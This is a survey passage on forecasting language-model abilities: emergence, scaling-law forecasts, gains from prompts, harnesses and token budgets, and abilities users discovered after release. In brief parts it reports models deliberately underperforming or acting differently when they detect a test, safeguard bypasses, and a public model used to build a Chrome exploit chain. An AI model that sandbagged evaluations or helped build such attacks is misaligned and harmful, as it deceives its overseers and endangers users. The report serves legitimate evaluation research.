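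More recent work examines whether an ability can jump between two models of the same size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training. On a test of adding numbers of unfamiliar length, the models fall into two clusters, roughly those that learned the skill and those that didn't. The clusters remain under a continuous measure, the loss on the token of the correct answer that the model predicts worst.

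If large models behave in the same way, a smooth average could hide sudden changes in individual models. Suppose a fifth of training runs at one size produce a model with a certain skill, half do at the next size, and four-fifths do at the size after that. The average over many runs rises gently, but each model either has the skill or lacks it. A company that can afford only one run at the largest size may get a model that lacks a skill the trend predicted, or has one several sizes earlier than expected. The evidence comes from addition, though, and nobody can train a frontier model a hundred times to check.

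Some researchers describe these changes as phase transitions, by analogy with water turning to steam. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for one in a character-level model with only 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare. They tracked word length, the number of correct and incorrect words, and the variety of vocabulary in its output. Early in training, these measures changed together as the model went from producing fragments to producing real words, but the shift was not visible in the loss curve.

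This is weak evidence about large models. It comes from training one tiny model, so it can't show what happens as models grow. The mirage objection also applies to the count of correct words, because a word is correct only if all its letters are. Hong and Hong do point to better evidence of sudden learning, in a phenomenon called grokking. Small networks learning modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) first memorised their training examples and did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, they suddenly got the new ones right.

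### Why a smooth curve may give no warning

Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that many famous jumps in ability depended on how researchers scored the answers, though critics have shown that some jumps don't. Neither side has shown whether anyone would have predicted a particular ability, which is the question that matters most to a bank or a hospital.

A smooth measure may be a poor guide to what people can do with a model. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that the dispute is partly about what a score means for real mastery of a task. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. For someone who needs the answer, exact match is often the right measure, and the jump it shows is a real change in the model's usefulness. In the table above, the small step from 0.95 to 0.99 per token turns a model that usually gets 20-token answers wrong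 into one that usually gets them right.

The smooth curve gives a warning only if someone plots it for that particular task before the ability arrives. They also need to know how many steps the task takes. If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per token gets a 20-token answer entirely right about 82% of the time, but a 200-token answer only about 13% of the time. And they have to decide what success rate would matter, which depends on the user. An accountant who can't check a model's answer may want it to be right nearly every time, while an attacker who can test each attempt automatically needs only one success. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would be useless to that accountant, but would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts.

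Many of the smooth curves in this debate were also found in hindsight. A researcher who already has the largest model's results can look for a measure that changes smoothly across all the models. Finding one shows that the change was gradual, but not that the small models' results were enough to predict it.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, investigated where predictability is lost in the calculation of a benchmark score. They studied five model families on a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks. At each step of the calculation, they checked how closely the models' results on each question tracked training compute.

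That calculation starts with the probability the model gives the right answer, out of all the text it could produce. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, this probability correlated closely with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% at the next step, which compares the right answer only with the wrong answers offered. It fell further when the researchers recorded only whether the model had chosen correctly.

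To predict a multiple-choice score, a forecaster would have to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale, as well as that of the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and each of the three wrong answers 1%, so it earns the point. A larger model gives the right answer 10% but one tempting wrong answer 15%, so it loses the point. Scaling laws for the loss don't show how the probabilities of wrong answers change, although Schaeffer and colleagues think that similar laws for wrong answers may be possible.

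They also found that the Brier score does almost nothing to restore the relationship with compute, although it had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper. So a scoring rule can remove an apparent jump and still leave performance on individual questions hard to predict.

Average scores over many questions are easier to predict than results on individual questions. Before GPT-4's release, OpenAI successfully extrapolated the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The overall trend was smooth even though larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and says well-chosen scoring rules can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it.

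Small models can also mislead forecasters because they are so sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law for the loss, but with 256 combinations the law was accurate. A forecaster who saves money on tuning may therefore see noise where there is a trend. Forecasts of abilities have the same problem, and errors in the predicted loss grow as the forecaster extrapolates to larger models.

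### Forecasts from compute to score

The most direct method is to skip the loss and fit a curve from training compute to the test score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with 130 training experiments and twelve benchmarks. Their formula is

−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*,

where *Q* is the share of questions that the model gets right, *C* is the compute, and *A* and *α* are positive constants that they fit for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero.

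The mirage argument leads to a formula of the same form. If the loss per token on correct answers falls as a power of compute, and an answer is right only when all *L* tokens are, then −ln *Q* is *L* times that loss and also falls as a power of compute. The resulting curve can look like a jump. With *α* = 0.2 and a model that scores 0.3%, successive hundredfold increases in compute would raise the score to about 10%, 40% and 69%. A researcher who had tested only the models at 0.3% and 40% might well call the ability emergent.

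Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their smaller runs and forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about two percentage points. It was largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points. Krajewski and colleagues argue that earlier methods, which first predict the loss or a similar quantity and then convert it into a score, add together the errors of both steps.

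These are good results, but 6.7 times is a short extrapolation. The method also needs small models that can already do the task a little. Krajewski and colleagues left out any run that scored less than five points above guessing, because such scores were too noisy to fit. Every existing model is likely to score about zero on the most worrying abilities, and the formula can't be fitted to those scores.

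One team trained all of these models with one recipe. A government or an investor might instead want to know what the whole field can get out of a given amount of compute. One approach, observational scaling laws, fits a common scale of ability to the benchmark scores of many public models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses thousands of public models to estimate the score that 98% of models fall below after post-training, for each amount of pretraining compute. This score is roughly the best that current methods achieve. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimate is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics.

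They tested the method by fitting this boundary to the models of one period and checking whether 98% of the models from the next three months stayed below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of 98%. On mathematics the boundary kept rising, so older models gave too low an estimate of what newer ones would do with the same compute. The boundary for instruction-following also moved, but less. The forecasts were least reliable on these two benchmarks, where post-training also contributed most, raising scores far above those of the base models. On a test of broad knowledge, by contrast, the base models were already close to the boundary.

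Readers can use this method to see how much better models of a familiar size are getting. They can't learn much from it about the next, larger model, because Zhang and colleagues tested it only within the range of compute that both periods shared. Its error figures measure how many models cross a line, so they can't be compared directly with those of Krajewski and colleagues, which measure how far a predicted score is from the actual one.

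### Finding a signal when small models score zero

If small models fail a test completely, a forecaster needs an easier version of the task or a more sensitive way to measure the failure. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed making the task easier by fine-tuning the small models on examples of it. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a smaller scale, and the more examples they get, the smaller that scale is. The forecaster records how the scale changes with the number of examples, then extrapolates to a model without fine-tuning. The method requires a series of small models and enough examples to fine-tune them.

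A more sensitive measure is how much probability a model gives to each step of a correct solution. A model that can't solve an olympiad problem may still give a high probability to the crucial step once it has read everything before it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) calls such measures proxy metrics. At each token of an expert's solution, the researchers record statistics such as how highly the model ranked the token that came next and how uncertain it was. They then average these statistics, giving more weight to the positions that seem most informative.

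Because the results change smoothly during training, Patel and colleagues could use early versions of a model to forecast its accuracy after up to 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of existing methods. They also used proxy metrics to rank 18 reasoning models on difficult tests. This ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by the models' loss on ordinary web text.

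That second figure matters for Pachocki's argument. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, but only if they were trained on the same pretraining data. The 18 models came from six families with different data and different post-training, and their loss on general text poorly predicted which could reason better. Loss is therefore more useful for comparing successive models from one developer than for comparing models from rival developers, though even one developer changes its data over the years.

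*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes the longest-range forecast, using a method that gives small models part of the answer. The hint may be the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden, or a stronger model may influence the small model's choice of each token. Scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that score near zero on their own. In the Delphi series of base models, unaided scores on GSM8K stayed at the noise level until training compute reached 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with more than about 10¹⁹ operations scored above 7%.

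Giving a model more help has much the same effect as making it larger, so van Adrichem and colleagues can fit one formula to both. They then set the help to zero to predict a larger model's score. With Delphi models that used at most 10²⁰ operations, they forecast the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within three percentage points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models' unaided scores was 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10²² operations still left it 12 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, forecasting from scores obtained with hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

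This is an impressive improvement, but the thousandfold forecast had an advantage that a frontier developer would lack. The teacher was an existing model that had the solution in front of it, and nobody has a stronger teacher for an ability that no model yet has. The other kinds of hint work without a teacher but still need correct solutions. The paper's main comparisons also leave out families in which every model scores zero without help. A safety team would want to know how the method does on those too, because its forecasts are of little use if it often predicts abilities that never appear.

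All these methods begin with a test, so someone has to think of the ability, write questions for it and decide what counts as success. Several also need the correct answers in advance. A developer could now use them to forecast when its models will reach a given score on a set of known software flaws, probably more accurately than was possible in 2022, but it couldn't use them to forecast the unnamed abilities that Pachocki expects.

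## Abilities a model has before anyone finds them

A model's test scores can keep rising after its training ends. Someone may find a better way to word the question, connect the model to a debugger, or run it on a problem for a hundred times longer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains" because they don't come from a better base model. Inference gains come from using more compute when the model runs. Systems gains come from additions to the finished model, such as elaborate prompts, tools, a harness, or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gains come from combining the model with something its developer and testers don't have, such as classified data.

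Fine-tuning does change the weights, but it usually costs so little next to the original training that many more people can afford it.

### Better prompts

The best-known late discovery is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Google's PaLM eight worked examples that included the reasoning as well as the answers. PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, slightly above that of a GPT-3 model that was fine-tuned for such problems and used a second model to pick its best solutions.

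Later that year, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that they didn't need the examples. They added the words "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer. They used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI already offered to customers. The table shows that model's scores on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. Two of the figures come from *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), a paper on using software to search for better wording.

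| Prompt | Score on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% |
| A longer sentence found by the software | 82.0% |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0% |

Any customer who thought to type those five words could have got the higher score. Another team had tried a similar idea in 2021, getting models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". Writing out the steps helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer at once, it must do all the steps of a sum in that one computation, but if it writes them down, it can use each result in the next step.

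Some of these gains did not come from better reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% without the phrase and 54.8% with it. But 12.7% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form. When Kojima and colleagues ended the original prompt with "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without any step-by-step reasoning. The same change raised the MultiArith score only to 22.7%, so most of the gain there did come from reasoning. On a test of common sense, step-by-step reasoning lowered the score slightly.

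### Gains measured in training compute

It is hard to say whether 20 points on an arithmetic test is a bigger improvement than 10 points on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compare such gains by asking how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. They call this the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it:

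1. Train a model with compute *C* and measure its performance without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute *C*, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* needed to reach that higher performance without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, for example, did better on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting than the 540-billion-parameter version did without it. Both models were trained on 780 billion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.9 × 10²³ operations for the smaller model and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for the larger, or about nine times as many. Adding a few lines of text to the prompt therefore improved the smaller model's score more than using about nine times the training compute would have.

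Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other techniques, using published results.

| Technique | Where it helped | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | several tests of reasoning | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | facts, mathematics, dates | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
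| A harness that explores many possible actions | short programming problems | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | mathematics | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

These figures are rough, and Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any one of them. Most of the gains apply to a narrow set of tasks, whereas extra training compute tends to help with everything. For example, the model with the calculator and search engine was no better at translation, even though it also had a translation tool. The gains also change over time. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with newer models, the gains were smaller.

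The measure also gives misleadingly high figures where larger models do hardly any better than small ones. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common falsehoods, giving a small GPT-3 a web browser and a way of choosing its best answer improved its performance more than scaling it up by a factor of 220. But GPT-3 models of every size had done badly on that test, so the measure would have equated almost any improvement with an enormous increase in compute. The measure can't be calculated for tasks that a bare model can't do at any size, such as operating laboratory equipment.

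### Fine-tuning

In their study of what post-training can achieve, Zhang and colleagues also found that base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, but the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. A developer who compares only the raw scores of base models could therefore rank a model below a smaller one that has less potential.

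It isn't always clear whether fine-tuning brings out an ability or teaches a new one. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser using 6,209 demonstrations and about 0.01% of the compute used for its original training. A model could hardly learn to read, summarise and weigh evidence from so few examples, so it must have had most of those skills already. It probably learned to operate the browser during fine-tuning. The distinction matters for understanding what pretraining does, but much less for estimating what an outsider could do with the model for a few thousand dollars.

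Safety training can also hide an ability. A model that refuses to answer questions about pathogens will score badly on a biology test, whatever it knows, and someone who gets past the refusals will find it more capable than its score indicated. The Frontier Model Forum therefore calls it good practice to check whether a low score comes from refusal or deliberate underperformance. A model that detects a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

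### Tools and harnesses

Some harnesses let a model do things it couldn't do through conversation alone. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep system gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it became the first language-model agent to find a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to the software's maker). Outside developers have built many other harnesses. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes "refinement loops" as the defining theme of the 2025 competition in abstract reasoning. These programs generate a solution, get feedback on it, and revise it repeatedly. Some use commercial models whose weights the entrants could not change.

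The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a software-engineering benchmark on which the best harnesses had added almost 40% in late 2024. It found that the newest model in a minimal harness had never matched the previous generation's best agent. The gap later narrowed, but AISI couldn't tell whether harnesses had become less important, the benchmark had become too easy, or outside developers hadn't yet caught up with the latest models.

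That question became more pressing in September 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and scores better by using fewer actions. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that on 3 September, the day Astra launched, it scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a model's memory.

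Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why this could happen. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had done surprisingly badly on the games. OpenAI's engineers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record of past moves when it grew too long. The engineers changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarize old material instead of deleting it, a technique called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

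ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the newer model's scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

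The last column shows that the scores in the middle column were approaching the limit of that harness rather than Astra's own limit. In the middle column, from low effort upwards, each increase in effort adds fewer points than the last, and the final one adds only 3.4. Someone who saw only those scores could reasonably conclude that Astra was close to its limit, somewhere in the mid-60s. Higher spending doesn't explain the difference, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

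### More compute at the time of use

A model can use extra compute to work longer on one attempt or to make more attempts. Testers usually cap this compute with a token budget, the amount of text the model can read and write before the run ends. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined how much ability these caps hide. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 5 and 30 million tokens for each attempt, used compaction, and let the models submit up to 999 answers. They also used AISI's existing results from cybersecurity tests with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

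On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token budget from the usual 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on average. This result is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems, so the gain amounts to fewer than one and a half problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, gained only 0.3 points from a budget about 600 times as large as usual. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. That may explain the small gain on HealthBench, where the model has no patient to examine.

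AISI found that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% when the token budget increased from 1 million to 10 million, so a tester who stopped at 1 million would have substantially underestimated what the model could do. Scores on one benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, rose by only 0.3 points between 16 million and 30 million tokens, but 16 million is already a large budget.

The effect was larger in cybersecurity. AISI and the security firm Irregular had warned in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do. In AISI's later work, about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. AISI also measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled human, and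 estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI had used for its earlier estimates, and about 14 hours with 50 million.

A cap on tokens hurts performance most on long tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. If a two-hour task needs 2 million tokens, a twenty-hour task needs about 20 million, and a model limited to 5 million will fail the longer task however capable it is.

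Newer models also get more out of a large token budget than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A tester who uses the same budget every year will therefore underestimate both how capable the newest models are and how fast models are improving. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

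As token prices fall, an ability that takes so many tokens that only a government could pay for it at release may be affordable for a small company a year later. Extra compute can also help weaker models catch up, which shortens the adaptation buffer. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally better Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

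### Restricted data and equipment

Goemans and colleagues give undisclosed software flaws, data on enhanced pathogens and specialised military hardware as examples of assets that could make a model more capable. A developer can't test for these gains without the asset, and the government or laboratory that has it may not want to share. Developers could work with national security agencies on such tests, but the results might not apply to anyone else's data.

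There is much less evidence for this route than for the others. Goemans and colleagues argue that the gains could be large, citing Davidson and colleagues' finding that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. But that finding came from published research, and no one outside government can say whether secret data would help as much. Few people hold such data, so the worry is mainly about states and well-funded laboratories.

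### Does the ability belong to the model?

Astra's score may be partly due to its harness, and it would be odd to call that part a hidden ability, just as it would be odd to credit a model with a hidden talent for multiplication because it can multiply long numbers with a calculator. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also objects to a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is the fair figure to compare with Sol's.

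TNW is right about the comparison, but its headline goes too far. As ARC Prize and OpenAI describe them, the adapter's features give the model no information about the games. They preserve the model's own earlier reasoning, which the standard harness withholds unless the model writes it into its notes. Much the same features brought Sol only to 38.3%. Sol played a different set of games, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but if a harness could supply the ability by itself, it should have raised Sol's score further. A better explanation is that Astra could already play the games but kept losing its earlier reasoning under the standard harness.

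ARC Prize nevertheless has a good reason to keep the standard harness, which lets it compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The adapter better shows what OpenAI's customers can do with Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9% figure to claim that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

In other tests, the setup supplies part of the ability. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give the model this feedback, but an attacker who can test each attempt automatically can. The 9.3-point gain also depends on generous scoring, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first answer or only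 the last, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

A bank that loses money to an attack should care about how easily other people can repeat it, and has little reason to care whether the model or the debugger made it possible. Developers can restrict access to a closed model, but once someone publishes instructions for building a harness, anyone can copy them and try the harness on every model they have.

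### What a test before release can establish

A model's score on a task depends on its harness, which includes the prompt and any tools, and on its compute budget. The model's ceiling is the highest score across every harness and budget that anyone could use. A test measures the score for one combination, or at most a few dozen, so it gives a lower bound on the ceiling. That bound is valid only if the model had not seen the answers and nobody picked out its lucky guesses.

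Nobody knows how far a model's best possible performance lies above its test score. If scores are still rising when the compute budget runs out, the result is too low, but the tester can't tell by how much. Even if scores have levelled off, that shows only that more compute wouldn't help much with that harness. Another harness might raise them, and nobody can try every harness because most don't exist yet.

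This is the main reason Goemans and colleagues argue that testing a model once before release is not enough. A developer can test only with the methods it knows at the time. After release, thousands of people look for better methods, which costs far less than training a new model, and the methods they find work on models that have already passed testing. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which might welcome rules that put some of the burden on the companies building on its models, but the argument holds regardless.

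The main objection is that the base model still limits what a harness or a bigger budget can achieve. Big Sleep, for instance, needed a model close to the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this but reply that cheaper gains let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level stays the same. AISI's results partly support the objection, since older models gained less from large budgets. But the same results mean that tests with a fixed budget will miss more as models improve.

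Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, which is a narrower question than what the model's ceiling is. A tester can try to imitate, for example, a criminal group with $20,000 and a month. They also suggest testing released models again when new techniques appear. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protections while a model is still some way below the level they consider dangerous. To set the buffer, a developer has to guess how much later techniques will add. With Astra, a change of harness added 37 points, so a developer that had allowed for a seemingly cautious 10 or 20 would have set its buffer too small.

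## Abilities that users discovered after release

As soon as users get access to a model, they start getting better results from it than its developer did in testing. Some of these discoveries are much stronger evidence than others. Other people have to get the same result before an ability is established as real, and the discovery reveals a gap in the developer's testing only if the developer hadn't already found the ability.

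### GPT-3 and the million users

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon let a limited number of outsiders try it. On 13 July, the web developer Sharif Shameem said on Twitter that he had used it to build a layout generator. He described part of a web page in plain English, and GPT-3 wrote the code in JSX, an extension of JavaScript. One of his requests, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, was for "a button that looks like a watermelon". Alongside Shameem's tweet, the article also quotes the games programmer John Carmack, who called the discovery that GPT-3 could more or less write code "almost accidental".

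Other users soon got similar results. Within two weeks, another developer had used GPT-3 to produce buttons for a different web-design framework. The essayist Gwern lists users who got it to write database queries and produce bar charts, and notes that Shameem's code often worked or needed only minor fixes. Business Insider reports that Shameem trained his tool on code from GitHub and Stack Overflow, in which case the ability would have come partly from his training. But few customers could fine-tune GPT-3 in 2020, so he may only have put examples in the prompt.

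A well-known example comes from Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI when it built GPT-3 and later co-founded Anthropic. At a conference in February 2023, he said that OpenAI had found unanticipated abilities while training GPT-3, such as speaking Italian and writing Python. The company learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. In his view, some of a model's abilities come to light only once a million people are using it. He added that he worried about unknowingly building a model that was very good at cyberattacks.

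People still repeat the remark, often without its context. It comes from a Washington Post story about Microsoft's new chatbot, *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023). Another newspaper reprinted the story as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. Matuschak (2023) quotes the remark next to the late discovery of chain-of-thought prompting in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*.

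The remark slightly overstates what happened. Gwern points out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the sample texts OpenAI published with GPT-3 already included a mostly working JavaScript tutorial. OpenAI therefore had evidence that the model could write JavaScript, and learned from the tweet that someone could turn this ability into a tool for building web pages. The discovery also didn't take a million people, since Shameem made it during a limited trial, about a month after outsiders first got access.

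In a September 2023 interview with the investment firm a16z, Amodei said that GPT-3's Python programming was what had really surprised him. OpenAI had not predicted this ability but noticed it before release, when it had still not discovered that the model could be used to build web pages. Standard tests gave little warning of either ability. Gwern complains that GPT-3's scores on the usual language benchmarks would not have led anyone to expect the variety of things it could write.

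### Chess, photographs and anonymous prose

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues a text instead of chatting. Within days Grant Slatton, a software engineer, reported that it played chess at a rating of about 1800, the level of a strong club player. He gave it the moves so far in standard chess notation and let it write the next one. He had earlier concluded that GPT models couldn't play chess, but he had tried only the chat versions.

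Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist, checked the claim by having several GPT models play hundreds of games against chess programs. He estimated the model's rating at about 1750, close to Slatton's figure, and found that it tried an illegal move in 16% of games. The chat models, including the newer GPT-4, were much less reliable. Post-training had apparently made the ability harder to reach, so someone who tested only OpenAI's most advanced chatbot would have missed it.

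The ability may not have surprised OpenAI. In a paper that December, OpenAI researchers mentioned that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher, so someone at the company had chosen good games for a model to learn from. If GPT-3.5 was trained on similar data, its chess ability was probably not an accident, even though the public learned of it from Slatton.

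Within days of the release of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, users discovered that it could work out where photographs were taken. They gave it holiday pictures and restaurant menus to locate. The model could zoom in on details and search the web, and it sometimes named the exact spot. It also beat Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player, at GeoGuessr, a game in which people place street scenes on a map.

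OpenAI already knew about this kind of ability because it had tested the image-reading version of GPT-4 in 2023 on naming the city in a photograph. The ability wasn't entirely new to the public either. In a brief TechCrunch comparison, the older GPT-4o gave the same correct answer as o3 more often than not. The change in April 2025 came partly from the model and partly from the large number of people who tried the same thing in the same week. The second factor also matters to people who post pictures from home, because many more people now know they can ask a model where a photo was taken.

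Language models can sometimes identify writers, in addition to places. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a test with the base version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The tester gave the model 143 words of an article by Timothy B. Lee, who writes for the same publication, and the model named him as the author. Lee wrote the article after the model's release, so the model couldn't have memorised it.

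This is a single success with a journalist who has published widely under his own name. Understanding AI says that base models can do this at least when their training data included other writing by the same author. A person who posts only under a pseudonym may therefore be much safer than Lee, unless they also publish in a similar style under their real name. To measure the risk to anonymous accounts, a researcher would have to test many such people and count both the wrong and the right names.

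### Problems nobody had solved

A model's solution to an open problem should be stronger evidence, since there is no known answer to copy, but it is easy to mistake a solved problem for an open one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he personally knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers rather than proving anything itself. The search was still useful to mathematicians, who had overlooked those papers.

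A firmer case came in January 2026, about a month after GPT-5.2's release, when Kevin Barreto settled Erdős problem 728 using GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes proofs a computer can check. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, although people later found similar results in the literature, proved by similar methods. Outsiders could use both systems, unlike the unreleased model whose proofs OpenAI later published.

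The newsletter thezvi reproduces an account from the autumn of 2026 in which Pliny, a pseudonymous user known for getting past models' safeguards, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a prompt full of spelling mistakes. Pliny told the model to spend every day attacking unsolved ciphers, theorems "or things of that nature", and to celebrate in capital letters if it succeeded. The model chose a set of puzzles by Jean-François Bouchaudy, a French enthusiast who simulates historical cipher machines. On the second day it reported solutions to two that had gone months or years without a listed solver. Bouchaudy checked both and listed Pliny in his tables as the first and only solver.

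In one respect this is the best evidence of the three, because the puzzles' author checked the answers and no solution had been listed for the model to find. It is less clear how difficult the puzzles were. They may have stayed unsolved for years because experts failed at them, or because hardly anyone tried, since few people work on simulated Hebern machines.

### A browser and a programming language

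In August 2026, a team at the security company XBOW used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public, to build an attack on Google's Chrome browser. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reports that loading a web page was enough to run the attacker's program on a user's Windows computer. Google confirmed and fixed the flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, the most it offers for a single report. XBOW says nobody used the flaws against Chrome users.

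The team built the attack in six days, but it had set itself the challenge in January and had taken two months to produce its first successful attack on Chrome. Expert researchers also directed the model throughout. The case shows what a very good team can do with a public model after months of practice, but it is weak evidence of what a novice could do. Google's payment is unusually strong confirmation of the claim, because the company had good reason to check it before paying.

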